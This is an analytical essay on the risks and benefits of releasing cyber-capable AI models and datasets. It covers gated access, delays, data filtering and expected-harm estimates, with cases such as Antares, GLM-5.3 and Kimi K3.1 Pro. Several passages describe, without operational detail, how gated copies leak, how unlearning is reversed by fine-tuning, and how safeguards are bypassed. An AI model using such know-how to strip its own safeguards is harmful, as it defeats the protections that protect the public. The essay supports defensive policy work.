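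In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, who runs security at the company Aisle, says she thinks limiting access harms defenders more than attackers, because defenders have budgets and purchasing rules to follow and attackers mostly don't. She compares the limits with the 1990s export controls on encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. Small companies and public bodies would lose most, since they can't hire experts to make up for the missing tools. The best opposing argument, as she puts it, is that limits can keep down the number of people able to carry out sophisticated attacks, even though they won't stop a government's hackers.

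Baloo called open weights "unquestionably both" a help to defenders and a gift to attackers. She expects defenders to gain more in the end but thinks attackers have the momentum for now, and she said whoever is fastest will win.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that the systems that stop one attack can go on to fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities. His comparison of gangs and hospitals was an illustration with no measurement behind it, but it matches the last of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, because hospitals gain little from a fix they can't install.

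*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) collects nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Saxe's points about numbers and control of the software are among the arguments for defenders. Two of the arguments for attackers, that defenders need their systems to be reliable and that they have more bureaucracy, explain Papadatos's hospital example. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field, which seems right, since Saxe's argument works well for Mozilla but badly for a hospital with old equipment.

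### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has defended open weights throughout this dispute, but he was already cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that an open model of that quality would be a harder case than earlier scares because the danger to computer systems was real.

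By early autumn he was more confident. GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. Attacks would have increased, but he expected existing trends to speed up, without a sudden jump.

A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, including some in GitLab, which companies use to manage their code. People called it Black October. At the end of the month, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and not a security expert. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming, which he described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that an exploit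 alone isn't enough to cause harm. Somebody using Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, would still have to get victims to visit the page.

The wave of disclosures doesn't show that he was wrong. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and told people about it, which is what defenders are supposed to do, and closed models were also finding flaws in large numbers. But disclosures can still do harm, because each public repair opens a patch gap.

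His original argument has a bigger weakness. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months after Mythos was announced, and defenders had been using Mythos to find flaws in the meantime. If the world coped with GLM-5.3 in September partly because of that work, this is weak evidence of what would have happened in April.

Better evidence would require knowing which attacks involved open models, and victims often can't tell. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and still couldn't determine whether its attacker used an open or closed model.

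### Small defensive releases

Most of this evidence comes from GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which are large general models. Hugging Face needed a model that could interpret thousands of unfamiliar commands, and one trained only to find flaws in source code would have been little help. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence for releasing general models openly than for the flaw-finding team's release.

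The evidence of harm from GLM-5.3 doesn't apply well to models that only point to a suspicious file, such as Cisco's Antares, either. GLM-5.3 worked for many hours on each version of Firefox, diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and combined several flaws. An attacker using Antares would have to do all of that separately.

Whether the team's release helps defenders depends on which defenders it has in mind.

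| Defender | Likely use for the team's flaw finder | What would still hold the defender back |
|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | Little, since it can run stronger models | Getting updates to users quickly |
| Small software company | Checking private code on its own machines | Staff to confirm and repair flaws |
| Volunteers who maintain free software | Checking code without paying for a service | Time to review reports |
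| Hospital | Almost none, since it writes little of its software | Installing updates on old equipment |

The small software company probably has the best case. A model that reads source code is most useful to people who have the source code, and for private software that usually means the maker. Criminals who download the same model can point it only at code they can get. With open-source software, both sides can scan the same files, so it matters more whether the maintainers have time for repairs. (The advantage on private code may shrink. Ament and colleagues note that AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code, and that Anthropic has shown Mythos doing this with Windows.)

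The hospital gains only indirectly, when its suppliers find flaws and it installs their updates. A better flaw finder also wouldn't fix many of the weaknesses on Saxe's list, because they aren't flaws in source code. For example, organisations leave administration pages open to the internet, don't require a second login step, or run software with known flaws.

Defenders gain less of an advantage from the release of the 40,000 examples and the checker. A laboratory such as Z.ai could use them immediately, but most defenders would benefit only after somebody had trained a tool on them and made it easy to use. By then attackers could have the same tool, or a stronger general model trained on the same data.

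The examples also contain repairs, so publishing them could create another patch gap. If the team includes flaws that developers fixed last month, it gives attackers a list to try on every organisation that has not yet installed the fixes.

A project that screens orders for synthetic DNA has less room for error. If its published files helped someone get a dangerous order past the screening, suppliers could update their software to stop the next attempt, but that would not bring back an order they had already shipped.

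## Can a release spread the defence without the wider capability?

The flaw-finding team could publish only part of its work, publish it later, or choose who receives it. Each option withholds something from people the team would rather not help, but most also withhold something from defenders, and some restrictions soon stop working.

| Option | What defenders keep | What others lose | What ends the restriction |
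|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, where the team runs the model for users | The findings, if they are willing to send in their code | Private, unlimited use | Theft or distillation of the model |
| Gated release | Full private use, once approved | An easy first copy | One approved user sharing the files |
| Delay | Full use later | At most the length of the delay | The release date |
| Smaller model | Most of the skill, in a good case | The larger model's extra skill | An equally good model from somebody else |
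| Withheld dataset or recipe | The finished tool, with no easy way to update it | The means to improve a stronger base model | Equivalent material from somebody else |
| Removing dangerous material before training | Most unrelated abilities | The removed knowledge | Further training, or supplying the knowledge from outside |

### Cisco's gate

Cisco combined three of these options when it released Antares in July 2026. It vetted the people who wanted the two smaller models, held back the 3-billion-weight model, and kept its training data private. Axios reports that Cisco worked with US government agencies on the release and wanted the vetting to keep the models away from criminals and other adversaries.

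Anyone who wants Antares-350M from Cisco's account, fdtn-ai, has to log in, share contact details and fill in a form. Cisco reviews each request by hand. But the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone who has the files modify them and pass them on.

Cisco released the two models on 21 July, and by 26 July the Hugging Face account edwardcapriolo was offering a compressed version of the larger one, Antares-1B, on a page with no form or approval step. The program Deliverance had shrunk the model from 3.4 gigabytes to 1.6, and the page invites visitors to try Deliverance. The licence allows all of this. The page also repeats Cisco's advice to restrict the model to authorised security staff. It showed only 14 downloads, so hardly anyone had found the copy, but Cisco no longer controlled who could get the model.

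A licence that forbade redistribution would have given Cisco grounds to ask Hugging Face to remove the copy, but it would not have stopped anyone from sharing the files privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also points out that restrictions on the original model are often missing from the modified versions people upload.

A gate becomes harder to maintain as it admits more people. If each of n approved users independently has a chance p of publishing a copy within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

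1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each approved user independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the files within a year. A gated release with 20 users then has about a 10% chance of a leak in that time, and one with 500 users has about a 92% chance. The true figure per user is unknown, and it's presumably higher under a licence that allows copying. Still, a gated release that serves hundreds of defenders probably won't contain the files for long.

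The leak seems to have done little damage in this case, because Antares only lists suspicious files and most of the files it lists are wrong. Alternatives were also available. A week before Cisco's release, Capital One had open-sourced VulnHunter, which reviews source code for the ways a hacker would most likely break in.

Holding back the largest model made even less difference. On Cisco's own test, Antares-1B scored only about 6% lower than Antares-3B. The decision probably protects Cisco's security products, which are due to include the 3B model, more than it protects the public. Publishing a smaller model is a useful precaution only if reducing the model's size weakens the dangerous skill more than the defensive one.

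Cisco's choice of task may matter more than its gate. It trained Antares to find the file that contains a flaw, not to build an attack. Anyone who wants an attack from the model would have to train that skill into it or use another tool, and a leaked copy doesn't change that. (Cisco didn't test whether Antares can write attacks, and it didn't train the model to refuse requests.)

The flaw-finding team could limit its own model in the same way. Its plan includes training the model to produce inputs that crash a program, which is a step towards an attack. The team could drop that part and train the model only to locate flaws and suggest repairs. But maintainers would then have to check each report themselves, because they would no longer have a crash, which is the quickest proof that a reported flaw is real.

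Cisco has kept its training data to itself more successfully than any other part of Antares. This also hurts defenders, because the data stops at April 2025, so the model may miss newer kinds of flaw, and outsiders who want to update it have to build their own collection. The model card for Antares-1B gives them a good starting point by describing how Cisco built its test. Cisco took public programs as they stood just before a security fix and used the files that the fix changed as the correct answers. Another developer could make training tasks from public fixes in much the same way. Withholding the 40,000 training examples therefore delays a competent competitor by some months, which may be all Cisco can expect.

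### Delay and hosted access

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying the model had become better at finding flaws than the company had planned. According to Axios, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments while Z.ai worked on the safeguards. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, the German site KIberblick reports in *GLM-5.3*.

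Tse and Galeev work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and wrote their framework with staff at Z.ai. They present the GLM-5.3 release as good practice, in which the developer asks what form of release is appropriate as well as whether to release at all. Asking both questions is sensible, but Z.ai was helping to assess its own decision.

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders a short head start, less than Firefox's typical patch gap of 19 days. If Firefox's developers had published a repair on the first day of the delay, criminals could have had the weights before most users had the repair. Defenders with access to Mythos had more than four months. The extra work on safeguards didn't achieve much either, since Anthropic's researchers still got round them easily.

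After the release, Z.ai kept some influence over large hosting companies. ilSoftware.it reports that the licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model and exceed a revenue threshold to undergo a security review by Z.ai. The review may help, but a criminal who runs the weights on a rented server can ignore the licence.

To prevent any acceleration, the team would have to wait until people could get an equally good open model from somebody else. That takes five months in the earlier example, where the team's model is two months behind the best closed one and open models trail by seven. By then the team's release would help criminals and defenders very little, because both could already get an equally good model elsewhere.

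A long delay therefore makes sense mainly if defenders can use the model in the meantime. Hosted access lets them do so while the team watches for abuse and fixes problems. But it works poorly for anyone with confidential data, such as the staff at Hugging Face during the break-in. The service will also close when the team's one year of funding runs out, whereas published weights would stay available.

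The same reasoning doesn't apply to the dataset. If nobody else is making a similar collection, publishing it never becomes harmless, and a delay only postpones the acceleration. It is still worth leaving out recent flaws until users have had the fix for a while.

### Removing dangerous material before training

All the options so far control who gets a model or when. A developer can also try to make a model safe for anyone to have by changing what it can do.

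Most attempts to release a defence without the wider capability come after the main training, and they don't last. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Recent studies have reversed it by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Anyone who runs the weights can also leave out a separate safety classifier, though Tse and colleagues still see some use for classifiers in preventing accidents and deterring unskilled users.

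Removing the dangerous material before training is more durable, because the model never learns it. The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

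Their filter works in two stages. The first looks for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these and go straight into the training data. The second stage passes the rest to a small language model trained to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. Running it takes less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list caught, between 8% and 9% of the total.

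O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology, not on real weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this set, though guessing among four answers should score 25%. The group therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. It also made a harder version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense didn't fall.

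The group then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology text related to the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection added after training, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

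O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the result shows that filtering can withstand an attack that uses little computing power. Someone who can fine-tune a model for 17 hours can usually do it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would more likely run out of good training data than computing power. The existing collections and tests on this subject cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only the harmless substitute.

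Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding one of the later-stage methods prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the group both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The group notes that a person who can find the right passage could also just read it, so the model may add little.

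These were small models that nobody would choose for real work, and the test covered a single subject. It also isn't clear how far the result extends, because other groups that filtered out toxic text found the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything.

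Hacking is somewhere in between. It involves some specialised knowledge, but much of it is ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot tried filtering the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Refusals had not worked for its previous model, Kimi K3. NIST reported in July that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive operations in government tests. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that material on hacking had got into the data for a middle stage of training and the environments where the model practises by trial and error. Moonshot removed it from both and kept the general programming material.

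The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the finished model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without filtering. The filtered model failed twice as often. But Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, according to The Next Web, so the new model would have gained 57.5 points without filtering. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The remaining gain presumably came from better programming and planning. The unfiltered version was close to full marks, so a harder test might show a larger effect from filtering.

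Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A release can meet that aim and still help others catch up with the frontier, and the rise from 33% to 81% suggests that this model gives hackers who rely on open weights much more capability than they had before.

ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot admits its model can still find security flaws, but says it does so less well than other advanced models. Moonshot also argues that open weights help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Those organisations lose the same skill that attackers do, because the test measured finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

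Filtering would do little for the flaw-finding team's own model, because it would remove the material the model is meant to learn. But other developers' filtering gives the team another reason to be careful with its dataset. If an attacker's main obstacle is a lack of good training data, 40,000 examples of flaws and an automatic checker could help restore much of what Moonshot filtered out. Few people could retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, because it needs so much memory. Its weights, about three trillion at one byte each, would fill 38 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs more. Retraining a smaller filtered model would be much easier.

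A more exact approach would be to train the risky skill into a separate part of the model, publish the model without that part, and give the full version only to approved defenders. Tse and colleagues mention early work on this, but researchers have so far shown it only at small scale.

### Who counts as a defender?

Gates, hosted access and separate versions all require somebody to decide who gets more. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* proposes a way to do this. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls its approach differential access, meaning that developers shape who can use AI's cyber skills so that defenders gain more than attackers. It describes three levels:

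| Level | Suitable for | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk skills | Opens access to everyone and encourages important defenders to use it |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk skills | Controls distribution and gives some defenders priority |
| Deny by Default | Higher-risk skills | Gives access only to selected defenders |

The boundaries between the levels are gradual, and some defenders get access at every level. The choice of level depends on what the model can do and on the defender's role and experience. Capital One's VulnHunter fits the first level, Cisco intended the second for Antares, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits the third.

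Ee and Kraprayoon, who proposed the idea, have since warned about its limits. Their paper *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) discusses Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of organisations. They think such restrictions gain useful time, because AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. But the restrictions also make the developer's claims about its model harder to check and divide organisations into those with the best AI and those without it. The first Glasswing members were mostly large American firms.

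It made sense to begin with them because a flaw in widely used software affects everyone who runs it, and small groups are less likely to leak. By the earlier formula, though, a gate lasts longest when it admits the fewest people, and a developer choosing 20 organisations will probably choose well-known ones. A volunteer who maintains important free software may have nothing to show a reviewer except an email address and a record of contributions. Cisco doesn't explain on its download page how it chooses between applicants.

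The team could get round part of this problem by checking who controls the code instead of who the applicant is. It could run the model itself and scan a program only for people who prove they are allowed to change it, for example by adding a file to its repository. A volunteer could do that as easily as a large company, but a criminal couldn't do it for other people's software. Z.ai launched a similar programme alongside GLM-5.3, in which maintainers of open-source software can have one of its models scan their code. The maintainers get the findings, and nobody outside Z.ai needs the weights. However, the team would have to pay for every scan, and companies with private code may not want to send it.

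Ee and Kraprayoon are more worried about organisations that access alone wouldn't help. Hospitals, water companies and ports often run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. They argue that giving such an organisation a powerful model does little unless somebody turns it into a tool that suits the organisation and helps to install it. They suggest working through the companies that already handle security for many small customers, and sending engineers to the organisations that need the most help. They also point to a US government programme that is spending over $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

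They also suggest choosing skills that help defenders more than attackers, such as keeping a list of all the software and devices an organisation has, checking their settings, sorting security warnings and testing fixes. Some of these tools might help an intruder who is already inside a network, but much less than a tool that finds flaws would. If the team built a tool that listed the updates a hospital had missed, the team could probably publish everything, including the dataset, without vetting anyone, but it would be solving a different problem from the one it set out to solve.

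## How can a project estimate its own diffusion effect?

The flaw-finding team can make a rough estimate of the harm its release would do in an afternoon. It divides the likely recipients into groups and guesses four numbers for each group i: the number of actors Nᵢ, the chance pᵢ that each one adopts the artifact, the counterfactual acceleration mᵢ in months, and the extra harm hᵢ that an actor does in each month it has the capability early. It multiplies the four and adds up the groups:

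expected harm = Σᵢ Nᵢ × pᵢ × mᵢ × hᵢ

The benefit to defenders has the same form, with the damage each defender prevents per month in place of hᵢ. Both sums compare publishing with running the same project closed, so they exclude flaws the team would have reported privately anyway.

Budget share appears nowhere in the formula, because the team can estimate adoption and waiting time directly.

The harm per actor-month is easier to guess in pieces. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. They do this with and without AI and compare the results. Suppose a ransomware group, which locks victims' files and demands payment, attempts 200 attacks a year and does $300,000 of damage when one succeeds. If a release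 raises its success rate from 1% to 1.2%, the extra harm is

(200 ÷ 12) × 0.002 × $300,000 = $10,000 a month

The 200 attempts come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), but the success rates and the damage are invented. The paper's count of attackers shows how rough such inputs are. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 gangs rent ransomware from its makers and that about 200 of these are organised groups of some ten people. They kept the 40% that attack medium-sized companies, the 40% of those that both lock and steal data, and the 29% of those that get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

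Nine security experts then estimated how AI would change these inputs for one type of attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The method is more useful for identifying which inputs people disagree about.

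### Three releases of equal cost

The figures in this example are invented. Three teams spend $2 million each. One publishes a classifier that detects harmful text, another publishes a model that finds software flaws, and the third publishes a general recipe for training reasoning models.

Few criminals can train a reasoning model, so the recipe reaches them through a laboratory that uses it and publishes the weights. If there is a 30% chance that a laboratory does this, and half of all criminal groups would then use its model, each group has a 15% chance of adopting a model trained with the recipe. The recipe's other adoption rates are calculated the same way.

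| Release | Who adopts it | Actors | Chance each adopts | Months sooner | Effect per actor-month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Criminal groups | 500 | 2% | 2 | −$10,000 | −$200,000 |
| Classifier | Lone offenders | 20,000 | 1% | 2 | −$100 | −$40,000 |
| Classifier | Small online services | 2,000 | 10% | 6 | +$1,000 | +$1,200,000 |
| Flaw finder | Criminal groups | 500 | 10% | 1 | −$10,000 | −$500,000 |
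| Flaw finder | Lone offenders | 20,000 | 1% | 1 | −$500 | −$100,000 |
| Flaw finder | Small software companies | 5,000 | 4% | 1 | +$5,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| Flaw finder | Volunteer maintainers | 10,000 | 2% | 1 | +$1,000 | +$200,000 |
| Recipe | Criminal groups | 500 | 15% | 0.5 | −$40,000 | −$1,500,000 |
| Recipe | Lone offenders | 20,000 | 3% | 0.5 | −$1,000 | −$300,000 |
| Recipe | Small software companies | 5,000 | 6% | 0.5 | +$8,000 | +$1,200,000 |

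Each release does $1.2 million of good. The classifier does $240,000 of harm, the flaw finder $600,000 and the recipe $1.8 million. The recipe saves the least time but does the most harm, because a reasoning model helps a criminal with most of his work, whereas a flaw finder helps with one step. The $1.8 million is an average of a 70% chance of no harm and a 30% chance of $6 million of harm.

### When the ranking changes

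The net effects are +$0.96 million for the classifier, +$0.6 million for the flaw finder and −$0.6 million for the recipe. Changing one guess at a time gives:

| Change | Classifier | Flaw finder | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$0.96m | +$0.60m | −$0.60m |
| The flaw finder saves everybody five months | +$0.96m | +$3.00m | −$0.60m |
| Half the defenders who adopt the flaw finder never repair anything | +$0.96m | $0 | −$0.60m |
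| 20% of criminal groups practise on the classifier | −$0.84m | +$0.60m | −$0.60m |
| The recipe saves three days | +$0.96m | +$0.60m | −$0.12m |

The team's release would save the five months in the second row if open models trailed closed ones by seven months instead of three. At five months, the flaw finder has the largest net benefit but also causes the most harm, at $3 million. Attackers and defenders gain the same number of months here, so changing that number raises or lowers both effects together and can't turn a good release into a bad one. A change in who adopts the tool or what they do with it could. For example, if 22% of criminal groups adopted the flaw finder instead of 10%, its net effect would be zero.

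The classifier goes from the best of the three to the worst if prompts that get past the public copy usually get past live services too, because many more criminals would then practise on it. The recipe is the most harmful only if it saves more than five days. If 30% of software companies used the laboratory's model instead of 20%, the recipe would break even.

None of these changes is extreme, so the team shouldn't trust a ranking that depends on a factor of two. The team can use the table to decide what to measure. For the flaw finder, the most useful measurements are how many criminals would adopt it and how many defenders would fix the flaws they find.

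### Estimating the months

A team can convert a measured gain into months if it knows how fast AI is improving on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α a number that depends on how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies, then

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

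A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Suppose the best open alternative scores 50% on a flaw-finding test, the team's model scores 60%, and α is 4. The gap in capability is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 4, or 0.10 units. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, so it takes 2.2 months to rise by the size of the gap. Their 95% range for the yearly rise, 0.45 to 0.67 units, puts the time between 1.8 and 2.7 months.

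That range makes the answer look more certain than it is. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which isn't perfectly true even of general models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on a coding test than the scale predicted. The assumption is much less accurate for a model fine-tuned for a single task. The frontier's speed may also be the wrong one to use, because people who rely on downloadable models are waiting for the next open model.

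Converting a capability gap into months depends heavily on how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI, which uses the same approach, reports that open models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, or 8 points on its capability index. But it also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes nearly seven months. A gap of 8 points equals four months only if the frontier has recently been rising at about 24 points a year.

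If no test exists, the team can ask when people would have expected something like its release. Cottier did this for GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, by combining three estimates:

| Evidence | Expected arrival | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in the computing power used to train models | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The trend for language models, allowing for the common case of a model ten times above it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
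| A researcher's remark that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories about a year ahead | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9

Cottier concluded that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. Two of his three estimates are outside that range. He admitted that the range should be wider, because it doesn't account for the estimates sharing some errors. The result also depends heavily on the weights he gave the estimates, which he chose by judgement. He thought the first estimate was too late, because it mostly predicts when an average model would use that much computing power, and GPT-3 was exceptionally large. Without that estimate, the result drops to about five months.

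A larger problem is that a model can arrive earlier than expected without speeding up other developers by the same amount. The two trends predict when somebody would have spent that much on training, but they don't measure how quickly others reacted. Cottier separately guessed that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months, not 11.

The flaw-finding team has no computing trend to use for a dataset of 40,000 examples. It could look at the dates of earlier, similar datasets, and ask several outsiders when they would expect the next one before telling them it exists. The experts who worked with Murray and colleagues each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers and guessed again. Estimates gathered this way are better evidence than one person's passing remark, and a small team could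 collect them in a few days.

### What to measure before release

The most important measurement is how much the artifact improves on the best open alternative, since no improvement usually means no acceleration. The project should test both models on private tasks with equally good tools, because Cisco's results for Antares showed how much the set-up can matter. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. They also recommend testing what a capable outsider could achieve by training the weights further, and repeating the tests whenever the data, training method or tools change.

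The team should also test its model on ordinary programming and tool use, before and after fine-tuning. If those scores rise above those of existing open models, the release helps people who have no interest in security, and the estimate should include a separate entry for them.

A trial replication is a more direct way to measure the time saved. The team could give ten outside developers the same base model, computing budget and goal, and let five of them use the dataset. If those five finish in three weeks and the others need eleven, the dataset saves people like them up to eight weeks. The real saving is smaller if somebody else would have published a similar dataset in the meantime.

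The outsiders have to resemble the recipients the team is worried about. Zhang recommends describing the imagined attacker before the test begins, as medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise the team may test its dataset on doctoral students and draw conclusions about lone offenders. These tests are expensive, and Murray and colleagues point out that the results soon go out of date, so they mostly rely on benchmarks instead.

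Adoption also depends on whether recipients help one another. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models without modifying them, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A project can safely assume a low adoption rate for lone offenders only if no professional team is likely to do the hard part for them.

### What to measure after release

Download counts are the easiest figures to get, but they measure file requests rather than users. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, by default a small file that describes the model, including requests that check the file without downloading it. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* adds that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user. The 839 monthly downloads of Antares-350M could come from hundreds of approved users, or from one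 whose software checks the file 28 times a day.

Download counts can be too high or too low. Lambert and Brand (2026) say in *The ATOM Report* that bots and automated tests inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts only once. They still find that downloads agree well with the other usage data they have. But they looked at about 1,500 prominent models, and errors that average out across large families may not do so for one small release. They partly address these problems by comparing a model with others of similar size and age. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B did at least 17 times as well as its target, and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short.

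A publisher on Hugging Face's top business plan can get a better count by paying for logs that give each user or internet address an anonymous code and separate full downloads from queries. The logs don't cover copies that people share elsewhere.

Derived models are better evidence that somebody has built on a release. Developers can record on Hugging Face which model they started from, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used these records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models, in which one IBM model had 146 descendants. The team should count later generations too, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original. Spam can inflate these counts too, while criminals and closed laboratories have no reason to declare what they used.

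Even a complete family tree of models wouldn't show what people do with them. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) makes this point and instead studies the public applications people build on Hugging Face. For a flaw finder, the team could ask maintainers which tool led to each bug report and how many of the flaws they repaired. That would test the guess about defenders, one of the most important in the table, but there is no equally good way to count criminals who use the tool.

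To estimate how long people would have waited without the release, which these figures don't measure, the team can record when somebody else publishes an equally good open tool. If one appears six weeks later, the release probably saved its users six weeks at most. The date is imperfect evidence, because the team's release may have helped the other developer finish or persuaded a third developer to give up.

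### Rare, severe harms

Multiplying the most likely value of each input usually gives too low an answer, because many inputs could be far higher than expected but not far lower. Murray and colleagues use a formula for the average of such a quantity:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the number of ransomware groups is between one and 40, and most likely ten, the average is 13.5. If each group makes between 75 and 500 attempts a year, and most likely 200, the average is 229. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, while multiplying the averages gives about 3,090, which is 55% more. When the experts estimated the total risk from AI-assisted ransomware, more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the average.

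A small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in the sum. Suppose the flaw finder's release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $20 billion of damage. That adds $2 million to the expected harm and turns the net benefit of $600,000 into a loss of $1.4 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the release still has a net benefit of $400,000. The team could not distinguish between these two probabilities with any trial or benchmark it could afford.

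The team can at least calculate the probability of an attack at which its decision would change, about 1 in 33,000 in this example, and ask security experts whether the true probability is likely to be higher. It should also ask how likely the release is to prevent such an attack, since a maintainer might find the crucial flaw before an attacker does. For a project that screens DNA orders, most of the expected harm may come from one dangerous order that gets through, and an estimate based on typical users would leave that order out.
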